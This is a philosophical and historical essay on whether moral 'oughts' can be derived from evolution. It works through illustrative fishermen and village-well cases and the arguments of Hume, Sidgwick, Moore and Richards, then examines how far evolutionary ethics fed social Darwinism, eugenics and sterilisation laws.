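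It may be true that a fisherman ought to share tonight's catch equally, but this does not follow from facts about how his ancestors survived. He can believe everything a biologist tells him about them, want to keep two-thirds of the catch, and still deny without contradicting himself that he ought to share equally.

An argument of the same form supports preference for one's own group. Suppose a village owns the only well in the district. In a drought its people drink first, and outsiders get whatever remains. By this argument, if villages with this norm outlasted more generous ones, the villagers ought to put outsiders last even when the outsiders are dying. Thomas Huxley had a similar case in mind when he said that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Sidgwick (1876) pointed out in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* that conflicting moral principles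 have all developed out of something earlier, so the fact that a principle developed cannot show whether it is true.

### The missing premise

David Hume described the general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He had noticed that writers on morality reason about what is the case and then suddenly start saying what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses something new, he thought they should explain how it can follow from statements that do not contain it. It can follow in trivial ways. "Grass is green" implies "either grass is green or we ought to give away our money", but nobody could use this to decide whether to give away their money.

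*Evolution to Autonomy* disputes Hume's authority on the subject, arguing that he modelled his philosophy on Newton's science and that later physics and biology have shown this science to be inadequate. But the fisherman's reply does not depend on Newton. New discoveries would only add factual statements to the argument, and the fisherman could accept those too.

An advocate can make the argument valid by adding a premise. "We ought to follow any norm that promoted survival" would do it, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt this premise for the same reason. It would be better to have a premise that explains why survival value matters. There are four main candidates:

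- Survival is good.
- The more evolved is better.
- A norm should do what it was selected to do.
- We want to survive.

### "Survival is good"

According to Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Sidgwick attributed a strong version of this premise to Frederick Pollock, a follower of Darwin, in which the ultimate good is "being with the promise of future being". Sidgwick replied in 1877 that it conflicted irreconcilably with common sense. He had given his reasons in his 1876 article, where he distinguished well-being from mere being. If a capacity to go on existing were all that made a form of life good, two equally numerous species would be about equally good, with the older slightly better because it had already shown that it could last. An ancient and abundant beetle would be better than a human being, and among people, high fertility would outweigh the finest moral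 and intellectual qualities.

Darwin's definition of the general good seems to avoid this result, because it mentions individuals "with all their faculties perfect" as well as their number. Sidgwick put that phrase in brackets when he quoted the definition, and explained in a note that "perfect" already implies some standard of what is good. If that standard differs from the one in the definition, the definition is wrong, and if it is the same, the phrase adds nothing.

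Sidgwick accepted that people have to live in order to live well. He thought that the moral sense had mostly enforced the habits that any early society needed to survive, and that no other merit could make up for a society's inability to survive. But he denied that every improvement in a society consists in making it more likely to survive.

Sidgwick developed this objection in *Methods of Ethics* against Leslie Stephen, who wanted to judge moral rules by the "health" of society, meaning its tendency to preserve itself. He replied that one of two equally durable societies may be far happier than the other, and that much of refined morality prevents pains that threaten nobody's existence. A rule against humiliating servants is an example. Stephen also claimed that his test was more scientific than the test of happiness. Sidgwick answered by quoting Stephen's own description of sociology as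 a collection of "unverified guesses and vague generalisations".

Few people would deny that survival is one good among others. But this weaker premise does not tell us whether to follow the village's norm, because we also have to know whose survival counts. Suppose 100 people own the well and another 100 live in the neighbouring village. If they share the water equally, 90 people survive in each village. If the owners drink first, 98 of them survive but only 40 of their neighbours do. The norm saves eight more owners, but 42 fewer people survive overall. It is right if only the owners' survival is good, but wrong if everyone's is. Selection might still favour the norm, but that would not make the neighbours' lives less valuable.

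The premise is less useful in the case of the fishermen. If one of them would starve on a third of the catch, the premise supports an equal division, provided that his survival counts. If both would have plenty to eat either way, it supports neither division. Yet most people would still think it unfair for one man to take two-thirds after they had done the same work.

The 2009 dissertation *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* tries to explain how the concern might widen. It starts by claiming that an organism's fitness benefits effectively make up what is intrinsically valuable to it. Kin selection, reciprocity and group selection then extend this value to some other organisms, and cultural selection extends it, in a certain respect, to every human being. The starting point is doubtful. A man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, with little effort, but few men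 who don't donate have missed the main thing of value in their lives. The extension also describes what people come to value, but doesn't show that a villager who values only his own village is mistaken.

### "The more evolved is better"

As Sidgwick observed in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), Spencer thought current moral ideas defective and wanted to establish the authority of a truer morality that would replace them. He did not claim that existing moral codes were right because they had survived. To establish the new morality's authority, he needed a way to rank stages of evolution.

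His ranking gives attractive results in both examples. The fishermen's conduct counts as highly evolved because they cooperate without injuring each other, and the villagers' as less evolved because they live at their neighbours' expense. But these results depend on how one measures evolution. Spencer also defined it as an increase in complexity, or "definite coherent heterogeneity", and Sidgwick noticed that an ancient society with a strict caste system was in some ways more heterogeneous than Victorian Britain. By that measure, a rule that gave each caste its own place at the well might count as highly evolved.

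Sidgwick also found that the leading theorists of progress disagreed about what came next. The French philosopher Auguste Comte expected governments to regulate more as societies developed and people's work became more specialised. Spencer expected them to do little except enforce contracts and stop people from interfering with one another. Both claimed to have based their predictions on the study of society. Even if they had agreed, they would still have had to show that the next stage would be better for the people in it, because specialisation can make each worker's life narrower even as it makes society more complex.

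G. E. Moore made the best-known attack on this premise. In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he made the same point as Thomas Huxley, that the fittest need not be the best. Moore added that evolution towards what we call higher forms is not a law of nature. It happened because conditions on the earth were favourable for a time, and under other conditions the same laws could produce a decline or human extinction. He thought people respected evolution because they took it for a law of nature, and respected laws of nature because they thought this desirable process was one of them.

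Moore accepted some uses of evolution in ethics. He saw no fallacy in holding that evolution has in fact been an improvement, or that more evolved conduct is a sign of better conduct because the two go together. But a person has to know what is better before he can test either claim. Moore also accepted that the theory may help people learn what they can achieve and how to achieve it. He thought the fallacy was to consider a course of conduct right only because evolution is heading that way. In his summary of *Naturalistic Ethics*, he suggested that without this mistake hardly anyone would have thought evolution important to ethics.

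### The open-question argument

Moore also had a general argument against defining "good" in natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* explains that a question is open if understanding the language is not enough to answer it. "Are bachelors unmarried?" is not open, because anyone who knows the word "bachelor" knows the answer. Applied to survival value, the argument is:

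1. If "good" meant "promotes survival", anyone who understood the words would know whether things that promote survival are good.
2. Understanding the words is not enough to know this.
3. Therefore "good" does not mean "promotes survival".

The villagers show why the second step is plausible. Someone who knows that their norm helped them survive can still wonder whether it is good, without being confused about what the words mean. Moore thought the same was true of any other natural description, including "more evolved" and "pleasant". He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse.

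An older argument, which Moore probably took from Sidgwick, makes the practical difficulty clearer. If "better" meant "more evolved", then "more evolved conduct is better" would mean that more evolved conduct is more evolved, which is true but gives nobody a reason to behave in a more evolved way. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, holds that Moore's argument therefore exposes an inconsistency in some naturalists but does not disprove naturalism. These naturalists want their principle to be true by definition, so that nobody can deny it, and also to be an important claim about how to live.

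The American philosopher William Frankena went further in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), arguing that the charge of fallacy begs the question. Moore accused his opponents of confusing two properties, such as goodness and pleasantness, but they believed that there was only one property with two names. Moore first had to show that there were two. Frankena also pointed out that an argument from facts to values becomes valid once someone adds a definition of the value as a premise. The critic then has to show that the definition is false.

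The meaning of a word is also distinct from the nature of the thing it names. People understood the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, which they could not have learned by thinking about the word. Similarly, goodness might turn out to be some natural property even though "good" does not mean the same as any natural description. PhilPapers' guide *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists this among the standard replies to Moore. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that he did not refute every kind of moral naturalism, though philosophers often accept his argument against the kind based on the meanings of moral words.

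This reply allows that someone could discover that goodness is survival value, but no one has yet done so. Chemists could identify water with a compound because its composition explained how water behaves. An advocate who identified goodness with survival value would have to show that the two coincide in the cases where we are surest of our judgement. The drought is one of those cases, and there they do not seem to coincide.

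### Was Moore fair to Spencer?

The Stanford entry *Herbert Spencer* says that Moore was wrong to accuse Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy, because Spencer distinguished the fittest from the best and judged conduct by happiness. Moore had conceded much of this. He admitted that Spencer was not the clearest example of the fallacy and suggested the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau instead, whose ideal was the expansion and intensity of life. He also wrote that Spencer's main view seemed to be that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it.

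Moore was less fair about the details. Spencer says at the end of his second chapter that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore objected that Spencer had shown only that such conduct was more evolved, and inferred that the fallacy had influenced him. But Spencer tries to supply the missing step in the next chapter, where he argues from pleasure. He explains his view badly by stating the conclusion too early, but he does not confuse "better" with "more evolved" here.

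Moore also suspected Spencer of thinking that "good" means "pleasant", partly because Spencer had said that virtue cannot be defined except in terms of happiness. This is weak evidence, since Moore himself thought that other ethical terms could be defined using "good" (Sinclair 2019). A person who believes that happiness is the only good, and regards this as a substantive claim rather than a definition, could naturally describe virtue as what produces happiness.

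Another of Moore's criticisms is much better. Spencer thought that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and if life contains more pleasure than pain. These conditions are not enough if pleasure is the only good. Suppose that one policy leads to a population of 1,000 people with a surplus of one unit of pleasure each, and another leads to 100 people with a surplus of 20 each. The first policy produces more life, and all of it is worth living, but it produces 1,000 units of pleasure while the second produces 2,000. Spencer has to either prefer the second policy or admit that he values the quantity of life for its own sake. If he values it for its own sake, he needs an argument for doing so, and evolution does not provide one.

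### "A norm should do what it was selected to do"

When a doctor says that a heart ought to pump blood, she means that pumping is its function, and she is not making a moral judgement. A biologist can explain this function by saying that hearts spread because they pumped blood. If norms also have functions, we could perhaps say what they ought to do without adding a value from outside. Waddington had relied on a similar idea.

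Norms may not have such functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a basic unsettled issue whether our capacity to guide ourselves by norms is an adaptation. If that capacity is a by-product of general intelligence, selection did not give it a function. But suppose it did, and fairness spread because it attracted reliable partners. The norm then serves its function when the fishermen divide the catch equally and each stays with the boat. Being fair to a partner who is too old to leave or retaliate does not serve that function, so this premise gives no reason to treat him fairly. If preference for one's own group spread because it helped groups defeat their rivals, as Choi and Bowles's simulation suggests it could have, the villagers' norm serves its function when their neighbours die of thirst.

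People also have no general duty to let their traits do what they were selected to do. Sexual desire, for example, spread because it led to children. A couple who use contraception prevent this effect, but the history of the desire does not show that they are acting wrongly.

### Robert Richards's defence

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, made the most determined attempt to derive a moral "ought" from evolution. Writing in The New Atlantis in 2017, Michael Ruse placed him among the thinkers who deny or play down the is–ought gap. Richards published his defence in 1986 and answered his critics the same year. Richards, in *Justification Through Biological Faith*, restated the argument roughly as follows:

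1. Suppose that kin selection and group selection, or something equally effective, led human beings to care about the welfare of their community, to help people in distress at a cost to themselves, and to approve of others who do so.
2. Human beings then evolved to reason by a moral rule as well as by rules of logic. The moral rule allows them to infer "I ought to do this" from "this would benefit the community".
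3. Someone who sees a child drowning can therefore validly infer that he ought to try to save the child.
4. If anyone disputes the rule, we can reply that human beings are fundamentally moral creatures, and that whatever is fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act in that way.
5. Philosophers justify any framework, including modern logic, by showing that it preserves judgements we are confident of. We can justify the principle in the fourth step in the same way.

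In the first step, Richards wanted to show that the evolutionary story, if true, would justify a moral conclusion. He did not try to prove the story at that stage.

The third step is valid for anyone who accepts the rule, but people may have evolved to use other rules too. A villager might just as readily infer "I owe him less" from "he is an outsider", and the inference would be valid by his rule. So we can't show that people ought to reason in a certain way just by showing that they do.

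Richards reports that the philosopher Alan Gewirth raised a similar objection. Evolution also gave people murderous impulses, Gewirth argued, so it explains immoral acts as well as moral ones and is not specific enough to justify either. He also asked what evolution adds if careful thought can lead people to the same moral principle. Gewirth himself derived morality from reason alone. He argued that anyone who acts must, to be consistent, recognise that he and everyone else who acts have rights to freedom and well-being.

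Richards answered that moral and immoral acts have different causes. He argued that people cannot act immorally when they intentionally act on altruistic motives and beliefs about what benefits the community, and that murderous impulses come from other kinds of selection. He added that evolution explains why careful thought leads people to the principle of altruism. In his view, reason only finds the means to ends that selection has set.

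This answers Gewirth about explanation, since a biologist can give different causes for kindness and murder, but it does not answer him about justification. Richards himself says that evolution gave people many selfish urges, and mentions "man the warrior". By the principle in his fourth step, a creature that is fundamentally a warrior ought to fight. Richards has to say either that altruism is fundamental to human beings and aggression is not, or that only altruism is the kind of fundamental trait we ought to act on. Selection produced both, so he needs some other reason for choosing altruism.

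His claim that altruistic motives cannot produce immoral acts follows from his definition of a moral act, which depends on motive. He accepts that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the good of his community acted morally. One can agree that the priest meant well and still think he ought not to have done it, in the sense of "ought" that a person needs when deciding what to do.

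In Richards's theory, culture determines who belongs to the community and what benefits it. William Hughes, another critic, objected that this would produce many inconsistent judgements in a society whose members disagree. Richards replied that a moral theory need not list specific duties, and that people learn from reason and tradition that skin colour and nationality are superficial. This is a good lesson, but it does not come from the evolutionary part of his theory. The villagers could know every relevant fact about their neighbours, including how much they suffer from thirst, and still ask why their welfare should count.

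The comparison with logic is also weaker than Richards thought. Hughes had pointed out that nearly everyone accepts the basic rules of logic, while people dispute basic moral principles. Richards cited a 1983 experiment on scientists without training in logic, in which 11 per cent did not recognise the simplest rule of inference as valid and almost 60 per cent failed with another elementary rule. This shows that people can overlook a sound rule. But someone who reasons by a bad rule of logic will sooner or later infer something false from something true. For example, if they conclude from a wet street that it must have rained, because rain always wets the street, a burst water main can prove them wrong. No comparable event would show the villager who thinks he owes outsiders less that he is mistaken.

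### "We want to survive"

An advocate can avoid most of these problems by appealing to what people want. If a woman wants to live and will die unless she takes a medicine, she ought to take it, unless she wants something else more. This conclusion requires only the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Wilson's most useful advice was of this kind, which Moore called a "humble, ancillary" use of evolution.

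A norm that promoted survival in the past may not promote it now. A taste for sugar probably helped people who seldom found any, but it harms people who can get it easily. Preference for one's own group may have a similar history. Villagers who seized a well a thousand years ago may have saved themselves, but two nuclear-armed nations that behaved the same way might destroy each other. Anyone who defends a norm by its survival value therefore has to study present conditions, and the norm's evolutionary history then adds little to the argument.

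What people ought to do will also vary with what they want. A fisherman who wants to survive has a reason to share fairly if he would otherwise lose his partner. If he is rich, or the partner will never find out, he has no such reason. People also often want other things more than survival, and a man who risks his life to bring water to the neighbouring village is not mistaken about what he wants.

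### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Recent naturalists often appeal to cooperation instead of survival. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that at least some moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. People who judged correctly which practices would sustain cooperation did better in their dealings with others, so selection partly favoured true moral beliefs. Sterelny and Fraser call this only a partial vindication, because moral thinking has several origins and not all of it evolved to track such facts.

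Moore's argument does not refute this view, since its defenders do not have to claim that "good" means "supports cooperation". Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, similarly notes that evolutionary theorists can now claim that their challenge does not depend on defining a moral concept or on inferring what people ought to do from evolution alone. The view also explains why the fishermen's norm seems right even when nobody would starve, because partners who cheat each other soon stop fishing together.

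The well is a harder case for this view. By drinking first, the villagers may strengthen cooperation among themselves but destroy it with their neighbours. A naturalist could say that the most inclusive cooperation counts most, which would condemn the norm. But a group of selfish cooperators can be very successful, and we can't determine which kind of cooperation to prefer from the facts about what sustains each. And if the outsiders are too weak to offer anything in return, refusing them water would end no cooperation.

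### What kind of "ought" does each premise give?

The word "ought" has several senses, and an argument can show that we ought to do something in one sense but not in another. The table shows what each premise implies for the two norms and which kind of "ought" it can support.

| Premise | Dividing the catch equally | Giving one's own village the first water | Kind of "ought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is good | Right if it keeps more people alive | Wrong if everyone's survival counts equally | Moral, but other goods may outweigh it |
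| The more evolved is better | Right by Spencer's measure | Wrong by Spencer's measure, uncertain by others | None if true by definition; otherwise it depends on a separate standard of what is better |
| A norm should do what it was selected to do | Right with partners who can leave or retaliate | Right if the norm spread by helping groups defeat rivals | Functional, as when a heart ought to pump |
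| We want to survive | Advisable if it helps us survive | Advisable if it helps us survive | Practical advice to people with that desire |
| Moral facts are facts about cooperation | Right | Right or wrong, depending on whose cooperation counts | Moral, if the identification is correct |

A man has borrowed money from a neighbour who is emigrating. He could safely keep it, and he wants to know whether he ought to repay it. Nobody's survival depends on the loan, so neither the goodness of survival nor his own wish to live gives him an answer. A biologist can tell him that his guilt is working as selection shaped it, but he may reply that he would rather it stopped. Even the appeal to cooperation is weak here, because if nobody finds out that he kept the money, nobody will be discouraged from lending. He would have a reason to repay it if it is wrong to take advantage of someone who trusted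 him. Most people believe that it is, and the principle would apply to him even if it had never helped anyone survive.

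## Did evolutionary ethics lead to social Darwinism and eugenics?

"Social Darwinism" is critics' name for doctrines that use struggle or selection to justify social policy. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing who has children. Many people blame evolutionary ethics for both, and for the harshness to the poor, wars of conquest and forced sterilisation that they associate with them. They may mean that evolutionary ethics would justify such policies if it were true, that promoters of the policies appealed to it, or that it helped to bring the policies about. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a general can appeal to a theory that does not support him, and a government can quote a biologist to defend a policy it would have adopted anyway.

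### Spencer, Sumner and the poor

Throughout his career, Herbert Spencer opposed tax-funded state aid to the poor. In *Social Statics* (1851) he argued that hardship taught people foresight and removed those who could not learn it, so a poor law would relieve some suffering now but cause more later. He counted the starvation of the idle among "the decrees of a large, far-seeing benevolence", and he applied the argument to widows and orphans too. But he thought it right for people to ease this hardship through private charity, out of natural sympathy, provided that they considered the long-term results. He later gave two parts of *The Principles of Ethics* to voluntary kindness.

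Spencer wrote *Social Statics* eight years before Darwin published the *Origin of Species*, so he was not applying Darwin's theory. The economist Thomas Leonard (2009) explains in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* that Spencer expected competition to make people exert themselves and their children to inherit the improvement. Without that inheritance, much of the promised benefit disappears. A woman widowed by a mining accident may be as capable as anyone, and hunger is more likely to stunt her children than to teach them foresight. Spencer never showed that poor relief caused more suffering than it prevented, which he needed to do because his ultimate standard was happiness.

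The Stanford entry *Herbert Spencer* associates Spencer's nastiest language with *The Man Versus the State* (1884), a polemic against reforms he thought were gradually bringing socialism to Britain. This is too generous, because the passages from 1851 are at least as harsh. But Spencer did not think winning a struggle proved anyone's merit. In the same 1851 book, he condemned the "piratical spirit" of imperialism and called territorial aggression unjust.

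William Graham Sumner (1840–1910), a sociologist at Yale, was Spencer's best-known American ally. In 1883 he wrote that a drunkard in the gutter "is just where he ought to be", because nature was getting rid of him. Here Sumner does infer what ought to happen from a natural process, and the inference is bad, since by the same reasoning a man with pneumonia ought to die of it. Sumner also described millionaires as products of natural selection. But Leonard points out that he seldom mentioned Darwin, and that he wanted the rich to do without government help as well. He opposed tariffs that protected industry, attacked the Republican Party in 1909 for serving the wealthy, and denounced the Spanish-American War.

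The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1889 that competition may be hard on the individual but is best for the race, because it ensures the survival of the fittest. Few other American businessmen seem to have argued this way. According to Leonard, they more often defended their wealth by appealing to religion, the common good or stories about poor boys who had worked their way up.

### Darwin on vaccination and aid to the weak

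Darwin came close to the later eugenicists in chapter 5 of *The Descent of Man*. He argued that the weak soon die among "savages", whereas civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and keep the sick alive. He thought vaccination had probably saved thousands of people with weak constitutions who would once have died of smallpox, and that these people then had children. He wrote that nobody who had bred domestic animals could doubt that this was "highly injurious to the race of man".

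In the next paragraph Darwin argued that people should still help the weak. This help comes from sympathy, he wrote, which we could not suppress "without deterioration in the noblest part of our nature". He granted that a surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he is acting for the patient's good, but deliberately neglecting the helpless would do great and certain harm now for a benefit that might never come. He concluded that we have to put up with the bad effects of helping, and hoped, without much confidence, that the weak in body or mind would choose not to marry. Darwin sounds like an advocate of neglect when writers quote only the first paragraph, but quoting only the second hides how much he had in common with Galton.

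The biology in Darwin's first paragraph is doubtful even by his own theory, in which fitness depends on the environment. Someone who would have died of smallpox in 1700 may live to eighty in a vaccinated town, and may be stronger in other ways than a neighbour who would have survived the disease. The moral argument in the second paragraph does not depend on survival value, so a reader who thought survival value decided what was right could accept the first paragraph and reject the second.

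### Galton and the wrong kind of fitness

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton introduced the word "eugenics" in 1883. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he had traced the relatives of eminent men and concluded that talent runs in families, though he gave too little weight to the education and connections that families also pass on. He first wanted gifted people to marry early and have many children, and later put more emphasis on discouraging births among people he considered unfit. In his memoirs of 1908 he proposed replacing natural selection with methods "more merciful and not less effective".

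Eugenicists feared that the wrong people were having the most children. Suppose a town has 100 professional couples with two surviving children each and 100 labouring couples with four. Two-thirds of the next generation will come from labouring families. A eugenicist would call this decline, but in the biologist's sense the labourers are fitter. Anyone who held that reproductive success confers moral authority would have to approve of this outcome, so the eugenicist needs some other standard for saying that the professional families are better.

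The sociologist Edward A. Ross, who coined the phrase "race suicide", practically admitted that his ranking of races did not come from natural selection. According to Leonard, Ross thought immigrants from southern and eastern Europe and from Asia were better adapted to industrial capitalism than Anglo-Saxon Americans, and would therefore outbreed them. He still called the immigrants inferior, even though natural selection was favouring them by his own account.

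Eugenics also fits badly with Spencer's politics, because someone has to decide who may have children and enforce the decision. The socialist Sidney Webb wrote that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire: "He must interfere, interfere, interfere!" Spencer shared the fear that poor relief helped the unfit to multiply. But his principle of equal freedom gives the state no ground for stopping a woman from having a child against an expert's advice, because she does not take away anyone else's liberty. Spencer also believed that acquired characters are inherited, so he had less need for selective breeding than Galton did.

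Many American supporters of eugenics wanted more government. In *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, Leonard finds that economists of very different politics supported eugenics, and says that it especially attracted progressive labour reformers. Royal Meeker, later the US Commissioner of Labor, argued in 1910 that a minimum wage was better than a subsidy to low wages because it would put the least efficient workers out of a job, and the state could then support them and prevent "the multiplication of the breed". In 1913 Henry Seager of Columbia University proposed isolating or sterilising people with hereditary defects, and counted as defective anyone who could not earn the minimum wage even after special training.

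### *Buck v. Bell* and the German law of 1933

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. Virginia followed in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, to test its law in court. Officials said that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. On 2 May 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one, and a surgeon sterilised her that October. Buck said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her and that she had become pregnant as a result. Her daughter later earned good marks at school, and died at eight. By the 1970s, about thirty states had sterilised more than 60,000 people.

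Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the court's opinion, argued that a state which can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask smaller sacrifices of people who "sap the strength of the State", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covers sterilisation. His argument relied on public welfare and a false belief about Carrie Buck's family, not on the survival value of any norm. The comparison with war would also justify almost anything short of death. Holmes was not a follower of Spencer, and in a 1905 dissent he had protested that the American constitution does not enact Spencer's *Social Statics*. Leonard quotes a letter in which Holmes said that upholding the sterilisation law brought him near to "the first principle of real reform".

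The German government passed the Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring on 14 July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took office. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, could order the sterilisation of people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness or "congenital feeble-mindedness", a diagnosis that doctors could apply to almost anyone who did badly at school or work. By 1945 surgeons had sterilised about 400,000 people, and historians estimate that some 5,000 died from the operation. In 1939 the regime also began to murder disabled patients, and it killed at least 200,000.

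### War and peace from the same biology

The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi made the plainest attempt to derive moral authority from victory. In *Germany and the Next War* (1911) he called war a biological necessity and argued that it gives "a biologically just decision", because the stronger nation wins. The American biologist David Starr Jordan, a leader of the peace movement, also thought about war in terms of selection, but he argued that it kills the fittest young men while weaker ones stay at home and have children.

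Socialists and anarchists found support in evolution too.

| Writer | Claim about selection | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich von Bernhardi | War replaces weak nations with strong ones | Prepare for war |
| David Starr Jordan | War kills the fittest and spares the weak | Keep the peace |
| Karl Pearson, statistician | Nations compete, so they should limit competition among their own citizens | Socialism and eugenics |
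| Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection | Women would choose better husbands if they did not need to marry for money | Socialism, without eugenic laws |
| Peter Kropotkin, anarchist | Animals that help one another generally do best | Cooperation without a state |

Bernhardi and Jordan disagreed partly about the facts. Bernhardi was thinking about which nation wins a war and Jordan about which of its men die, and both kinds of selection could happen in the same war. But more biological evidence would not have settled the whole dispute. If a large country conquers a small one and loses few of its own men, Jordan's objection does not apply. Bernhardi would still need to show that the conquest was just, and the size of the victor's army is not evidence of that.

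### How much did the theory cause?

Harshness to the poor and wars of conquest are much older than evolutionary ethics. Parliament passed England's severe Poor Law of 1834 when Spencer was fourteen, and Spaniards conquered Mexico three centuries before the theory of natural selection existed. Nineteenth-century writers could use evolution to make such conduct seem respectable, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped without them. Bernhardi's book may have encouraged some German officers, but the German government would have had the same allies, rivals and mobilisation plans to consider in 1914 without it.

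The connection with eugenics is stronger. Galton said that reading the *Origin of Species* had changed his thinking. Darwin's son Leonard led the British eugenics society from 1911 to 1928, and according to Commonweal he recognised his father's part in the movement. Farmers had bred animals selectively for thousands of years, and Plato had proposed doing the same with people. Darwin's theory made people fear that human quality depended on natural selection and that medicine and charity were reversing it. This made sterilisation seem urgent to people who might otherwise have thought it merely unpleasant.

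But the theory was not enough to produce the laws. Britain, the country of Darwin, Spencer and Galton, never passed a compulsory sterilisation law. Sweden passed a sterilisation law in 1934 under a Social Democratic government, which did not aim to leave the poor to the struggle for existence. Differences in religious opposition, the power of institutions and the cost of keeping patients probably explain more than the theory does about which countries passed such laws. Prejudice also shaped the science. Farber sees the history of eugenics as a case of people using science to turn social biases into policy, and Ross's treatment of immigrants fits that description.

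Historians still disagree about how much Nazi racism owed to Darwinism. Daniel Gasman claimed in 1971 that the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, an admirer of Darwin, was largely responsible for connecting academic science with racism in Germany. Richards, who defends evolutionary ethics, replies that most scholars of Hitler's rule do not claim a strong link between Darwin's biology and Hitler's racism, though many use the vague phrase "social Darwinism" to describe Hitler's ideas. Nazi leaders certainly used the language of struggle and selection, but hatred of Jews was centuries older, and the regime could have persecuted them without any theory of evolution. The 1933 sterilization law would have been harder to write without the eugenicists, because its list of hereditary conditions came from their work.

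### Hofstadter and the historians who revised him

The American historian Richard Hofstadter made "social Darwinism" a familiar term with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). According to the historian Robert Bannister, Hofstadter's account had two phases. The first was the defense of free markets and rugged individualism, mainly by Spencer and Sumner. In the second, after 1896, other writers used evolution to defend imperialism, racism and eugenics, but also socialism and progressive reform. In his conclusion, Hofstadter denied that Darwinism had to be a defense of competition or force, and judged Kropotkin's reading of it as logical as Sumner's.

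Bannister published his own study in 1979. In a new preface to *Social Darwinism* (1988), he asked readers to stop looking for people who were social Darwinists and to consider the label's role in political arguments, where it was mostly an accusation. He found little more than fifty uses of the term in the main social science journals between 1890 and 1940, and only four in the *New York Times* from the middle of the nineteenth century to 1940.

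Hodgson (2004), in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, searched a large database of journals and found the term "social Darwinism" in only nine of more than 42,000 articles and reviews from before the First World War. None used it from 1925 to 1931, but sixteen did in 1945 alone. In all the years he searched, only one writer clearly endorsed something he called social Darwinism: Collin Wells, who in 1907 used the name for a mixture of eugenics and individualism. Early critics of social Darwinism usually had war and racial struggle in mind, both of which Spencer and Sumner opposed. No article in the database called Spencer a social Darwinist until 1937. The Marxist scholar Bernhard Stern seems to have been the first to apply the term to Sumner, in 1933, and Hofstadter did the same in 1941.

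Leonard's figures show how much Hofstadter's book changed the use of the term "social Darwinism". From 1944 to the middle of 2007 it appeared in 4,258 articles and reviews. Even allowing for the growth in the number of journals, it was about thirty times as common as it had been before 1916. A third of the later articles also mention Spencer or Sumner. Leonard thinks the book contains two Hofstadters, one who disliked free markets and called their defenders social Darwinists, and another who recorded the racism and eugenics of the progressive reformers. The second used the name "Darwinist collectivism" and never called a progressive a social Darwinist. Readers remembered the criticism of free-market defenders and mostly forgot the material on progressives.

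How often people used the term "social Darwinism" does not show how common the doctrine was. Hardly anyone used the word "racism" in the nineteenth century, though many people were racist. Hodgson accepts this, and says that his subject is the history of the term. People's rejection of the name also shows little about what they believed. Hodgson quotes the sociologist Lester Ward, who protested in 1907 that he had never seen a Darwinian principle in discussions of social Darwinism. But Leonard quotes Ward's claim in 1903 that war had been the "chief and leading condition of human progress", which many people would call social Darwinism.

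Mike Hawkins, a historian of political thought, answered the revisionists in 1997 by defining social Darwinism as the world view that biological laws govern human beings, population growth leads to a struggle for existence, selection spreads useful traits, and all this explains much of social life. By this definition, the doctrine was common and its holders had very different politics. Hawkins has a good case that the rarity of the name proves little. But his definition is wide enough to include people who used selection only to explain society and drew no moral conclusion from it. O'Connell and Ruse also keep the label in *Social Darwinism* (2021), and ask whether the idea really came from Darwin or Spencer.

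Darwin's biographers Adrian Desmond and James Moore go further and argue that social Darwinism was part of his theory from the beginning, because he took the struggle for existence from Thomas Malthus's essay on population and from a society of competing manufacturers. Leonard replies that Wallace discovered natural selection independently and was a socialist who wanted to nationalise land and give free bread to the destitute. Wallace's case shows that the theory was not simply a defence of capitalism, but Darwin still shared some opinions of his class, as the passage on vaccination confirms.

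The revisionists are right that Spencer was neither a eugenicist nor an imperialist, and that Hofstadter gave later readers a misleading picture of him. The correction also has political uses. The libertarian magazine Reason, for example, used Leonard's article to accuse Hofstadter of distorting Spencer's views. But critics did not invent the arguments they called social Darwinist, even if they later applied the name to too many people. Sumner did write about the drunkard in the gutter, and Bernhardi did derive justice from victory.

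### What the abuses prove

As Hodgson points out, a scientific explanation does not become false because bad people used it, so the sterilisations are no evidence against natural selection. The same holds for policies. Meeker's appalling reason for supporting a minimum wage is no argument against paying one today.

Evolutionary ethics differs because it claims to tell people what they ought to do. If a moral theory implies that an atrocity is right, that is a good reason to reject it. But critics still have to show that the atrocity follows from the theory, and for several of the abuses they cannot. Spencer's ethics does not imply that conquest is right. His hostility to poor relief depended on mistaken beliefs about inheritance, which he could have given up while keeping happiness as his standard. Ross's eugenics contradicted the idea that whoever leaves more descendants is better.

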